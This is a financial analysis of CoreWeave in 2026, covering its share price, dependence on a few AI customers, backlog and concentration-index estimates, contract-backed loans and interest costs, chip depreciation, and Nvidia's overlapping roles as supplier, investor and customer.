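CoreWeave's shares fell about 24 percent in the week to November 20, to around their 2025 IPO price of $40, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%* (2026). The whole market was falling that week, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 8 percent. *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026) reports that the shares then recovered to $56.93 before dropping 16 percent from that high, which puts them at about $48.

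On December 4 alone, CoreWeave fell 12.23 percent, while the S&P 500 fell 1.47 percent. By the same simple method as before, its abnormal return was −10.8 points, almost the reverse of April 10. But Arm, Oracle, SoundHound AI and UiPath, four other AI-linked stocks named in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026), fell by an average of 9.2 percent. Measured against them, CoreWeave's abnormal return was about −3 points. EconoTimes probably picked those four because they had fallen so far, which would make CoreWeave's fall look too small by comparison. Even so, investors seem to have been selling AI stocks in general that day, which would explain most of CoreWeave's drop without any news about its contracts.

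## CoreWeave's dependence on a few customers

In the quarter before CoreWeave announced its agreement with Anthropic, two customers provided 65 percent of its revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the top two provided 54 percent. Nearly all of that change came from customers CoreWeave already had, and a few companies that build AI models still hold its largest contracts.

### Shares of revenue

CoreWeave discloses what share of its revenue comes from each customer that provides at least 10 percent. Fortune reported from CoreWeave's listing documents that in 2024 these customers were Microsoft and an unnamed company. *Wiki/Primary documents*, a website that quotes CoreWeave's annual report, gives Microsoft's share for 2025. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the SEC, gives the figures for the first quarter of 2026, and *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives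 those for the next two quarters.

| Period | Largest customer | Second | Third | Total of those at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62% (Microsoft) | 15% | under 10% | 77% |
| 2025 | 67% (Microsoft) | under 10% | under 10% | 67% |
| First quarter 2026 | 45% | 20% | under 10% | 65% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 36% | 26% | 10% | 72% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 30% | 24% | under 10% | 54% |

The total rose in the second quarter only because a third customer reached the 10 percent threshold. The top two customers' combined share fell from 65 to 62 percent.

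In its quarterly reports, CoreWeave calls these customers A, B, C and D, and warns that a letter may stand for a different company than in an earlier period. Customer A accounted for 67 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 24 percent a year later. The revenue amounts suggest that Customer A was Microsoft in both quarters, though given CoreWeave's warning, Sean reasonably declines to treat it as one company.

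| Quarter | CoreWeave's revenue | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | $982 million | $707 million | under 10% |
| Third quarter 2025 | $1,365 million | $915 million | under 10% |
| First quarter 2026 | $2,078 million | $935 million | $416 million |
| Second quarter 2026 | $2,575 million | $927 million | $670 million |
| Third quarter 2026 | $3,661 million | $879 million | $1,098 million |

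Customer A's three quarterly amounts for 2026 add up to 33 percent of CoreWeave's revenue for the nine months, and Customer B's add up to 26 percent. CoreWeave's November 12 report gives the same nine-month shares, so each letter almost certainly refers to the same customer in all three quarters. Customer A seems to be Microsoft, because its payments continue from Microsoft's 2025 payments without a sharp change. If so, Microsoft is paying about as much as it did a year ago, and its share has fallen because CoreWeave's revenue is 2.7 times as large.

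Anthropic can't be Customer A or B, because both were large customers before April. It therefore paid CoreWeave less than $366 million in the third quarter, if anything.

The other customers are spending more too. In the third quarter of 2025, all of CoreWeave's customers except Microsoft paid about $450 million. A year later, the customers other than A and B paid $1.68 billion. This increase is better evidence of a broader business than the decline in Microsoft's share, which Customer B alone could have caused. But according to Sean, existing customers provided about 90 percent of the year's increase in revenue.

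### The Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta contracts

Microsoft's contracts have to be judged mainly from its payments, which were about $3.4 billion in 2025 and $2.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At the start of 2025, one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for about 85 percent of CoreWeave's backlog of around $15 billion. Microsoft would therefore have owed about $13 billion. Subtracting its payments since then leaves about $6.6 billion, less than two years' worth at the current rate.

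Microsoft has probably ordered more since then. In November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that it had signed a sixth contract with an unnamed "leading hyperscaler". If that was Microsoft, the remaining sum is larger. Even so, much of Microsoft's business with CoreWeave may come up for renewal well before the contracts with OpenAI and Meta end.

CoreWeave has published more about those two companies. The table draws on its quarterly report, a results announcement (CoreWeave, 2025) and its annual report. The first row is OpenAI's total commitments of $22.4 billion minus its September order.

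| Customer | Signed | Maximum value | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, earlier agreements | by May 2025 | $15.9 billion | — |
| OpenAI, expansion | September 2025 | $6.5 billion | May 31, 2031 |
| Meta, first large order | September 2025 | $14.2 billion | December 2031 |
| Meta, expansion | March 2026 | $21 billion | April and December 2032 |

These are maximum values. CoreWeave may receive less if it delivers late or if outages entitle the customer to credits. Some contracts also let CoreWeave resell capacity that a customer has committed to, which would reduce what that customer pays.

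CoreWeave also pays for some of its business in shares. In March 2025 it gave a "strategic customer", widely reported to be OpenAI, about 9 million shares in connection with a new contract. The shares were worth $350 million at the listing price.

Meta's expansion includes new capacity until December 20, 2032, and additional capacity until April 10, 2032, which Meta took by using an option in an existing contract. When CoreWeave announced Meta's September 2025 order, it mentioned an "option to meaningfully expand", and Meta signed for more within about six months. This makes the "potential to expand" in the Anthropic announcement somewhat more credible, although CoreWeave did not call that an option.

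Customer B is more likely to be OpenAI than Meta. Customer B was paying an annual rate of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's commitments average about $3.7 billion a year if they run from spring 2025 to May 2031, and its payments would start below that average and rise above it. Meta's first large order averages $2.3 billion a year, and its expansion does not start until 2027.

Meta could soon pass both current leaders. Its $21 billion expansion adds about $3.5 billion a year if Meta spreads the spending evenly from 2027 to 2032. The earlier order brings Meta's total to $5.8 billion a year, compared with about $3.5 billion for Microsoft at its present rate.

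### Shares of backlog

The largest customer's share of CoreWeave's backlog fell from about 85 percent at the start of 2025 to 50 percent at the end of June and no more than 35 percent at the end of September, according to *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. Microsoft's share of revenue fell much less, from 72 percent in the first quarter to 67 percent in the third.

Microsoft accounted for most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 because the machines it rented were already running under earlier contracts. OpenAI's new contracts were added to the backlog immediately but produced little revenue that year. Half of the June backlog was about $15 billion, close to the $15.9 billion OpenAI had committed by then, so OpenAI had probably replaced Microsoft as the largest customer by backlog.

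In early 2026, CoreWeave came to depend less on Microsoft for current revenue and more on Meta for future revenue. Microsoft, its largest customer, accounted for 67 percent of revenue in 2025 and 45 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Meta's expansion, signed in March, raised its total orders from $14.2 billion to $35.2 billion. Counting those orders at full value, Meta accounted for at most 21 percent of the backlog in December and at most 36 percent of the services CoreWeave had under contract in March.

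At the end of March, CoreWeave had a backlog of $98.8 billion in services still to deliver under its contracts. It expected to earn 36 percent of that within two years, another 39 percent in the two years after, and the remaining quarter, about $25 billion, in the fifth through seventh years. A customer with a large share of the backlog can therefore take years to account for a large share of revenue.

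Meta's signing date also narrows the estimate of Anthropic's contract. CoreWeave announced the Meta expansion on April 9 but had signed it in March, so the $98.8 billion backlog at the end of March already included it. By the end of June, the backlog was $104.2 billion, at most $5.4 billion higher. Adding the $2.6 billion of revenue earned in between gives no more than about $8 billion of net new business in the second quarter. If Anthropic signed in April and no other customer canceled a large order, its contract is worth at most about $8 billion. The earlier ceiling of $21 billion applies only if Anthropic signed before the end of March.

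By September 30, Meta's $35.2 billion was at most 27 percent of the $132.5 billion backlog, unless Meta had ordered more. The roughly $25 billion in commitments from unnamed customers, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, is nearly a fifth of the backlog. CoreWeave's future revenue is more concentrated than its named contracts suggest if those commitments came from Meta or OpenAI, and less concentrated if they came from a dozen new companies.

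Some customers outside the AI industry, such as Jane Street and the machinery maker Caterpillar, signed up or bought more in 2026, but they are unlikely to have ordered nearly as much as Meta.

### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which here is the sum of the squares of each customer's percentage share of revenue. A company with one customer scores 100², or 10,000, and a company with ten equal customers scores ten times 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large customers extra weight, so one customer with 60 percent of revenue adds 3,600 points, while six customers with 10 percent each add 600 in total.

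CoreWeave's disclosures put the index between about 1,476 and 1,912 in the third quarter of 2026. Customers B and A contributed 30² + 24² = 1,476 points. The other customers added almost nothing if each was tiny, and at most about 436 points if four were just under 10 percent and one was 6 percent.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal customers that would produce the same score.

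| Period | Index | Equivalent number of equal customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,069 to 4,278 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| 2025 | 4,489 to 4,798 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| First quarter 2026 | 2,425 to 2,750 | 3.6 to 4.1 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 2,072 to 2,336 | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 1,476 to 1,912 | 5.2 to 6.8 |

By this measure, CoreWeave's third-quarter business was about as concentrated as that of a company with five to seven customers of equal size, compared with just over two in 2025.

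A new customer affects the index in two ways. It shrinks everyone else's share, which lowers the score, and it adds its own squared share, which raises it. If the new customer provides a fraction *s* of the enlarged revenue, the result is:

new index = (1 − s)² × old index + (100 × s)²

The table applies this to Anthropic, starting from CoreWeave's annualized third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion and the lowest possible index of 1,476. It assumes a five-year contract at full delivery, that Anthropic was not yet paying CoreWeave in that quarter, and that other customers' payments stay the same.

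| Assumed contract value | Payment per year | Share of revenue | New index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $0.4 billion | 2.7% | 1,406 |
| $8 billion | $1.6 billion | 9.9% | 1,297 |
| $21 billion | $4.2 billion | 22.3% | 1,388 |

Adding Anthropic as a customer would lower the concentration index in all three cases. The $21 billion contract would lower it less than the $8 billion one, because Anthropic would then be one of the customers CoreWeave depends on. With this starting mix of customers, a new customer that accounted for more than about 26 percent of revenue would raise the index.

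The largest reduction in the table is 179 points. The lower figure for the index fell by 949 points between the first and third quarters of 2026, without any large contribution from Anthropic. Customer B and the smaller customers paid more while Microsoft's payments stayed level, which spread CoreWeave's revenue far more than this one contract could.

### Nine of the ten leading model providers

CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading AI model providers use its platform, based on its own list, which it did not publish. The most likely exception is a company with many computers of its own, such as Amazon or SpaceX's AI subsidiary, but this is a guess.

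Chinese companies make the best models with downloadable weights, so a worldwide ranking might include several of them. CoreWeave would find it harder to reach nine out of ten on that list than on one made up mostly of American and European companies.

The count of nine providers gives a provider that rents a few racks for an experiment the same weight as OpenAI, which has $22.4 billion of commitments. In the third quarter of 2026, only two customers each accounted for at least 10 percent of CoreWeave's revenue. If the nine providers are all separate customers, at least seven of them paid less than $366 million each that quarter.

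This claim is easy to confuse with one CoreWeave made in November 2025, that nine of its own ten largest customers had signed more than one agreement. The tenth had only just joined. The November claim is more useful evidence because it shows that customers come back, though repeat orders also help a customer reach the top ten.

If nine of the ten model providers have already signed up with CoreWeave, as claimed, the company has almost no large AI developers left to add, which limits how much further it can diversify. It can sell more to its existing customers, which may increase its dependence on them, or find customers in other industries, which usually need far less computing capacity.

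### Customers who could cut back together

Anthropic diversifies CoreWeave's business in one respect, because it decides for itself how much capacity to rent and may still need CoreWeave's machines if Microsoft decides to rely on its own data centers. CoreWeave warns investors that customers may develop competing services or, with limited notice, redesign their systems to need less from it. Each additional large customer reduces the damage if any one of them does so.

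Anthropic also competes directly with OpenAI. If companies switch from OpenAI's models to Claude, OpenAI may need fewer machines and Anthropic more. CoreWeave now rents to both, so additional revenue from one could offset part of any loss from the other.

This protection does not help if overall demand for AI falls. CoreWeave says that more efficient models might need fewer chips, larger models might stop producing better results, or people might run AI on their own phones and computers instead of in large data centers. Any of these changes would affect Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic at about the same time.

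Anthropic is also a large customer of Microsoft, which rents computing capacity from CoreWeave. If Anthropic stopped growing, CoreWeave could lose business from both companies.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every customer's yearly spending is equally uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 percent, and the correlation between any two customers is ρ. A correlation of 0 means their spending moves independently, and 1 means it moves in step. With H as the concentration index divided by 10,000, the uncertainty of CoreWeave's total revenue is:

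standard deviation of revenue = 30% × √(H + ρ × (1 − H))

The table uses the lowest index for 2025 and for the third quarter of 2026, then adds Anthropic with an $8 billion contract. The 30 percent figure and the 0.6 correlation are illustrative assumptions.

| | Independent customers (ρ = 0) | Closely linked customers (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20.1% | 26.5% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 11.5% | 24.4% |
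| With Anthropic added | 10.8% | 24.2% |

If CoreWeave's customers were independent of one another, its uncertainty would have fallen by more than two-fifths since 2025, and adding Anthropic would reduce it a little further. If they are closely linked, nearly all of the uncertainty remains. Even an unlimited number of small, closely linked customers could not bring it below 23.2 percent, because they would still tend to cut back in the same years.

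The short-term danger is smaller than in the model, because customers under long contracts cannot cut their payments at will. CoreWeave earned 98 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from committed contracts. In a downturn, Microsoft and Meta would keep paying what they owe. CoreWeave would lose revenue when contracts ended, or earlier if a customer could no longer pay.

The customers also differ in how much they depend on AI for their income. Microsoft has software and Meta has advertising, so either could pay CoreWeave for years even if its own AI products failed. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money almost entirely from AI. By adding Anthropic, CoreWeave has spread its revenue over more companies but increased the share that comes from those most dependent on AI. Anthropic's cash from its stock market listing makes a missed payment unlikely for the next few years.

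Customers such as Caterpillar and Jane Street offer CoreWeave a different kind of protection because their main income does not come from selling AI. They might still cut their AI budgets if the technology disappointed them, but they could pay their bills from other income. For now, orders from such customers are probably too small to make up for a large cut by Meta or OpenAI.

CoreWeave expects a few customers to keep dominating its revenue because their contracts are long. OpenAI's latest order and both of Meta's orders end less than 19 months apart, between May 2031 and December 2032. If demand for AI is weak then, CoreWeave will have to find new customers for many aging machines in a short time.

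## How CoreWeave pays for the capacity

CoreWeave has to buy the chips for a contract before it can collect any rent on the machines, and its income is far too small to pay for them. It borrows most of the money, partly against the contracts themselves. By the end of September 2026 it owed about $46.9 billion, and it spent 23% of its revenue that quarter on interest.

### From contract to loan

CoreWeave often borrows through delayed-draw term loans, taking the money in parts as it buys equipment. On August 10, 2026, it closed one for up to $2.6 billion.

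CoreWeave borrows through a separate subsidiary for each loan. The subsidiary for this one is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC (CoreWeave, 2026). The lenders have a claim on nearly all the assets of the subsidiary and its own subsidiaries, so if it stops repaying the loan, they can seize the machines and the income from them. The customer contracts matter more to the lenders than the chips, which lose value with age. Because the contracts are take-or-pay, the lenders can estimate the subsidiary's income for years ahead.

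The subsidiary could draw the August loan until December and paid 0.5 percent a year on the undrawn part, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). A company that borrowed $1 billion at 9.5 percent interest in four equal parts, three months apart, would save about $34 million after the fee, compared with borrowing everything on the first day.

The parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., sells the GPUs to the subsidiary. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that the lenders' share of equipment costs ranges from 60 to 90 percent. Under the newest agreement, lenders provide at most 70 percent, so the parent has to find at least 30 percent elsewhere.

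Once the machines are running, the customer's payments go into an account for that deal. The lenders receive their interest and principal from it before the parent can take what is left. Starting no later than the end of 2026, the subsidiary must keep available cash of at least 1.35 times its loan payments. If it owes $100 million in a year, it needs at least $135 million.

The parent has also guaranteed the August loan, so it must pay if the subsidiary cannot. It guarantees most of its other contract-backed loans. Under one older loan, CoreWeave cannot reduce its repayments without the lenders' consent, even if it agrees to charge the customer less. The parent may then have to make up the difference.

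### How the customer's credit affects the rate

Lenders charge less when they are more confident that the customer can pay. They set the interest rate as a margin over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. The table shows CoreWeave's contract-backed loans of 2026. The customers' names for the March and August loans come from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Maximum loan | Customers behind the loan | Moody's rating | Margin over SOFR |
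|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3 | 2.25 points |
| May 18 | $3.1 billion | two, unnamed | Ba2 | 4.50 points |
| August 10 | $2.6 billion | Anthropic, Jane Street, Hudson River Trading | Ba2 | 5.50 points |
| December 7 | $4.3 billion | Meta | — | 3.00 points |

The March and May loans are the easiest to compare. Friedman points out in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that they closed seven weeks apart, with the same lead banks and a similar structure. The main difference was that the two customers behind the May loan did not have investment-grade credit. As a result, CoreWeave paid an interest rate 2.25 percentage points higher on that loan, or an extra $22.5 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed.

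The March lenders accepted a lower rate even though CoreWeave did not guarantee the loan. CoreWeave described the loan as non-recourse, meaning that lenders cannot claim the money from CoreWeave if its subsidiary fails to pay. The lenders relied instead on Meta, whose contracts behind the loan were worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the amount borrowed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

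Customer credit does not explain all the differences in the table. The August loan had the same rating as the May loan but cost a full point more. The customer contracts behind it last about three years on average and the loan about five, so the lenders also carry the risk that CoreWeave cannot rent out the machines again at a good price. Investors had also become more cautious. Banks first offered the August loan at a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 points and a price of 99 cents on the dollar, and later discussed 5.5 points and 97 cents. At 97 cents, CoreWeave would receive $2.52 billion and owe $2.6 billion.

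### The loan linked to Anthropic

The August loan is the only 2026 loan that public reports connect with Anthropic. CoreWeave described the customers only as AI, financial services and technology companies. The three customers' names come from an earlier Bloomberg report, which The Energy Mag cites. The report linked the loan to capacity for Anthropic but did not identify the April contract, although no other contract between the two companies is public.

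If the April contract backs this loan, the contract may run for about three years instead of CoreWeave's usual five. But three years is an average across several contracts, so Anthropic's could be longer.

The contract's size is harder to infer from the loan. If the $2.6 billion covers 70 percent of the equipment's cost, the equipment costs about $3.7 billion. Nscale's campus, where Anthropic is also a customer, needs about $35 billion of chips per gigawatt. At that price, the loan would support a little over 100 megawatts for all three customers. But CoreWeave may finance other phases of Anthropic's contract separately. Jane Street alone has $6 billion of business with CoreWeave, which is probably more than $3.7 billion of equipment could bring in over three years, so the loan may well cover only part of what these customers ordered.

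By September 30, the subsidiary had drawn $1.56 billion, which under the 70 percent limit means at least $2.2 billion of equipment spending. CoreWeave was therefore already buying machines for this group of customers, though not necessarily for Anthropic.

### A simplified contract

The terms of Anthropic's contract are private, so the following example uses a hypothetical customer that rents $1 billion of equipment for five years.

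| Assumption | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $1,000 million | round number |
| Rent, years 1 to 5 | $450 million a year | Anthropic will pay Nscale about 47 percent of the chips' cost each year |
| Rent from a new customer, year 6 | $300 million | a third less, because the chips are older |
| Running costs | $185 million a year | 41 percent of the original rent |
| Loan | $700 million | 70 percent of the equipment |
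| Interest | 9.5 percent | 5.5 points over an assumed SOFR of 4 percent |
| Repayment | five equal payments of $182 million | includes interest |

CoreWeave (2026) reported an adjusted EBITDA margin of 59 percent for the second quarter. This is the share of revenue left before deducting interest, tax, depreciation and some other items such as share-based pay. The other 41 percent went on running costs such as electricity, buildings and staff.

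Over six years, the contract would produce this result:

| | Total |
|---|---|
| Rent from the first customer | $2,250 million |
| Rent in year 6 | $300 million |
| Running costs | −$1,110 million |
| Equipment | −$1,000 million |
| Interest on the loan | −$211 million |
| Left for CoreWeave | $229 million |

During the contract, the subsidiary has $265 million a year left after running costs, which is 1.45 times its yearly loan payment. That would narrowly meet a required ratio of 1.35.

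The next table uses different assumptions. If the start is delayed by six months, CoreWeave has already bought the equipment and drawn the loan, so it pays interest during those months without receiving rent. It has no running costs until the machines start, but the chips still become obsolete six years after purchase.

| Case | Left for CoreWeave |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $229 million |
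| Six-month delay, customer accepts a later end date | $138 million |
| Six-month delay, end date stays the same | $63 million |
| Interest of 12.5 percent | $157 million |
| Chips earn rent for five years instead of six | $114 million |
| Delay with a later end date, 12.5 percent interest and five-year chips | −$134 million |

CoreWeave could absorb any one of these problems, but not all three together. The customer's willingness to extend after a delay is worth $75 million, which helps explain why CoreWeave was keen to keep the full value of its delayed 2025 contract. If the chips wore out after only four years, CoreWeave would lose about $151 million, because it would also miss a year of the original rent.

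If the customer had Meta's credit, the result would also rise by about $75 million, to about $304 million, because the interest rate would be 6.25 percent at the March loan's margin.

The example leaves out the cost of the parent's own $300 million. If CoreWeave borrowed that money for five years at 9.675 percent, the rate on bonds it issued in June, the interest would reduce the $229 million to $84 million. At 16 percent, the contract would lose $11 million.

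The mismatch in the August loan adds another risk. If the customer in the example left after three years but the loan ran for five, a new customer would have to pay at least $367 million a year to cover the running costs and the loan payment. The rent could therefore fall by at most 18 percent, or by only 4 percent if the ratio had to stay at 1.35. CoreWeave may have reduced this risk by repaying more in the early years, but its public filings omit the repayment schedules.

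### How long the chips last

Companies spread the price of a machine over the years they expect to use it, rather than counting it all as a cost in the year they buy it. Accountants call this depreciation. CoreWeave has depreciated its servers over six years.

In the example, six-year depreciation is $167 million a year, and the contract shows a profit of about $32 million in its first year after interest. Four-year depreciation would raise the annual charge to $250 million and turn that profit into a loss of about $52 million. The customer's rent and CoreWeave's loan payment are the same in both cases. Investors therefore worry that long depreciation periods make GPU clouds look more profitable than they are.

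CoreWeave's depreciation and similar charges came to about $1.38 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than half its revenue, judging by the gap between its adjusted EBITDA and adjusted operating income. If all of those charges came from equipment depreciated over six years, depreciating it over four would have added about $690 million in costs and turned the $128 million of adjusted operating income into a large loss. The effect would be somewhat smaller because some of the charges relate to buildings and other assets.

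Rental prices in 2026 support the longer life. Intrator said in August that CoreWeave's older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, Fortune reported. Prices for Nvidia's Ampere chips, introduced in 2020, also rose in the third quarter. But customers were short of capacity and had few alternatives. Global Data Center Hub warned that such prices end when supply catches up, and many of CoreWeave's current machines will reach their fifth or sixth year around 2030.

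### The third quarter of 2026

CoreWeave's business grew quickly in the first nine months of 2026, but so did its borrowing. The table combines figures from The Energy Mag, Fortune, Global Data Center Hub and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The debt figures use slightly different definitions.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
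|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Net interest expense | $536 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $740 million | $626 million | $709 million |
| Free cash flow | −$4.7 billion | −$5.7 billion | −$7.5 billion |
| Debt at the end | $25.2 billion | $35.6 billion | $46.9 billion |

In the third quarter, CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million, after losses in the previous three quarters. Its interest bill was four times as large, which was the main reason for its net loss of $709 million. The average interest rate on its debt was 7.9 percent. At that rate, interest on $46.9 billion of debt is about $3.7 billion a year, even without more borrowing.

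CoreWeave's adjusted operating income should still be less than its interest expense in the fourth quarter, but by a smaller amount. The company expects interest expense of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion for the quarter, and its full-year forecast implies fourth-quarter adjusted operating income of $747 million to $847 million.

CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.98 billion in cash in the third quarter, and it paid $9.44 billion for equipment, so its free cash flow was minus $7.47 billion. Without $2.13 billion in advance payments from customers, its operating cash flow would also have been slightly negative.

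CoreWeave reported capital spending of $14.5 billion for the quarter, about $5 billion more than it paid in cash. Credit from suppliers and unpaid bills probably account for much of the difference. For all of 2026, it expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion, according to Dina, almost three times its forecast revenue.

Negative free cash flow is normal for a company building this fast, and CoreWeave could reduce the outflow by signing fewer new contracts. It would still have to pay for what it has ordered and repay its debt. The principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during the third quarter.

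### Debt at the parent company

Contract-backed loans make up less than half of CoreWeave's debt. The seven loans that Cape Fear Advisors examined totaled about $17.6 billion at the end of September, less than two-fifths of the company's debt. The rest includes bonds, convertible notes, a bank credit line and $6.9 billion of credit from equipment suppliers.

This parent-level debt pays for costs that the contract-backed loans don't cover, including the parent's share of each equipment purchase. Bondholders are more exposed than the subsidiaries' lenders if CoreWeave runs into trouble, because they have no claim on particular chips and cash from a contract reaches the parent only after the subsidiary has paid its own loan.

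Investors therefore demand much higher returns. The bonds CoreWeave issued in June at 9.675 percent yielded about 15 percent in mid-October, and Wheatley reported in November that some CoreWeave bonds yielded more than 16 percent. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. If the June bonds had five years left, a yield of 15 percent would mean that a bond with a face value of $100 cost about $82. CoreWeave's payments on existing bonds stay the same, but it would have to offer a similar yield to sell new ones.

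On November 10, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said that the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". This is sensible, because those rates could eliminate the profit on a contract like the one in the example. It is also a large change, since senior notes and convertible notes accounted for $14.5 billion of the $25.9 billion increase in CoreWeave's debt in the first nine months of 2026.

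CoreWeave could still borrow cheaply against a contract with a creditworthy customer. In late November, banks were preparing a loan backed by Meta at about 7 percent. Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, contrasted this with the far higher rate that CoreWeave's own bondholders demanded. But each such loan gives its lenders first claim on the income from another contract, which may make CoreWeave's bonds riskier.

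### Prepayments from customers

CoreWeave plans to replace much of its bond borrowing with money from customers. It expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits from signed contracts in the three months after November 10. Customers had prepaid on 70 percent of its deals in 2026, sometimes for the full value of the contract.

If $9 billion of prepayments replaced debt at 7.9 percent, CoreWeave would save about $710 million a year in interest at first. The saving would shrink as CoreWeave delivered the service and used up the prepayments. Customers may ask for a lower price in return for paying early, but CoreWeave has not disclosed any such discounts.

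The $9 billion is only slightly more than CoreWeave's negative free cash flow in the third quarter. More than $3 billion of it is for infrastructure already running, so CoreWeave can spend that money on new sites or on repaying debt. The rest is for machines that CoreWeave still has to deliver. Because a customer that pays in advance pays less later, CoreWeave will also receive less cash when it has to cover its running costs and loan payments.

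CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion of funding on December 7, 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, divided it into four parts:

| Source | Amount | What CoreWeave gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders, against Meta's contract | up to $4.35 billion | interest of 3 points over SOFR |
| Jane Street | $3.0 billion | units that include a right to buy shares at $95 |
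| A new, unnamed customer | more than $1.5 billion | future computing capacity |
| Buyers of new shares | about $650 million | shares at the market price |

The package fits the November plan, since none of it is ordinary unsecured debt. But shareholders bear some of the cost, because their stakes shrink when CoreWeave issues new shares. Jane Street is now both a large customer of CoreWeave and a large investor in it. Amazon and Google have a similar dual relationship with Anthropic, but as investors and suppliers.

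### Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that CoreWeave buys, so it earns money whenever CoreWeave expands. It also owns part of CoreWeave and bought another $2.0 billion of its shares in 2026. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay for CoreWeave capacity that other customers did not take, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until 2032.

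Nvidia invests in Anthropic too. It offered to invest up to $10 billion in November 2025 and bought non-voting shares a year later. It therefore has a stake in both the customer and the supplier in the April agreement, and it sells the chips that CoreWeave needs to fulfill the agreement.

Nvidia's part in financing CoreWeave may grow. According to Wheatley, Intrator said that customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would meet most of CoreWeave's capital needs in 2027.

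### The dispute over circular money

Critics call such arrangements circular because the money Nvidia puts into CoreWeave can return to Nvidia as revenue when CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips, including any that Anthropic rents. Amazon's investment in Anthropic draws the same objection.

Borrowing magnifies the effect. If CoreWeave used Nvidia's $2.0 billion to cover the 30 percent of equipment costs that lenders do not finance, it could buy about $6.7 billion of equipment. Some of that money would pay for other companies' parts, but Nvidia's sales could still easily exceed its investment.

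The usual reply is that the money ultimately comes from real customers. Programmers and companies paid Anthropic nearly $17 billion to use Claude in the third quarter, when Anthropic's computing costs were $9.9 billion. The entire $10 billion that Nvidia offered Anthropic is less than two months of that revenue. Meta and Microsoft can pay CoreWeave with money from their advertising and software businesses. Nvidia's $2.0 billion was about 6 percent of what CoreWeave raised from net borrowing, prepayments and private share sales in the first nine months of 2026.

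These figures are good evidence that Nvidia is not creating most of the demand for CoreWeave's machines, but they do not show that the machines will earn enough to repay the debt. CoreWeave's interest expense exceeds its operating profit even in a shortage, when it can raise prices. Anthropic's customers can also reduce their spending much faster than CoreWeave can repay a five-year loan.

Nvidia's several roles would also make a fall in AI spending worse for it. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in CoreWeave and Anthropic would lose value, and it might have to pay for capacity that CoreWeave could not rent to anyone else. It would have less money to support its customers when they needed it most. CoreWeave's credit from equipment suppliers rose from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the third quarter, but CoreWeave has not broken down the total by supplier.
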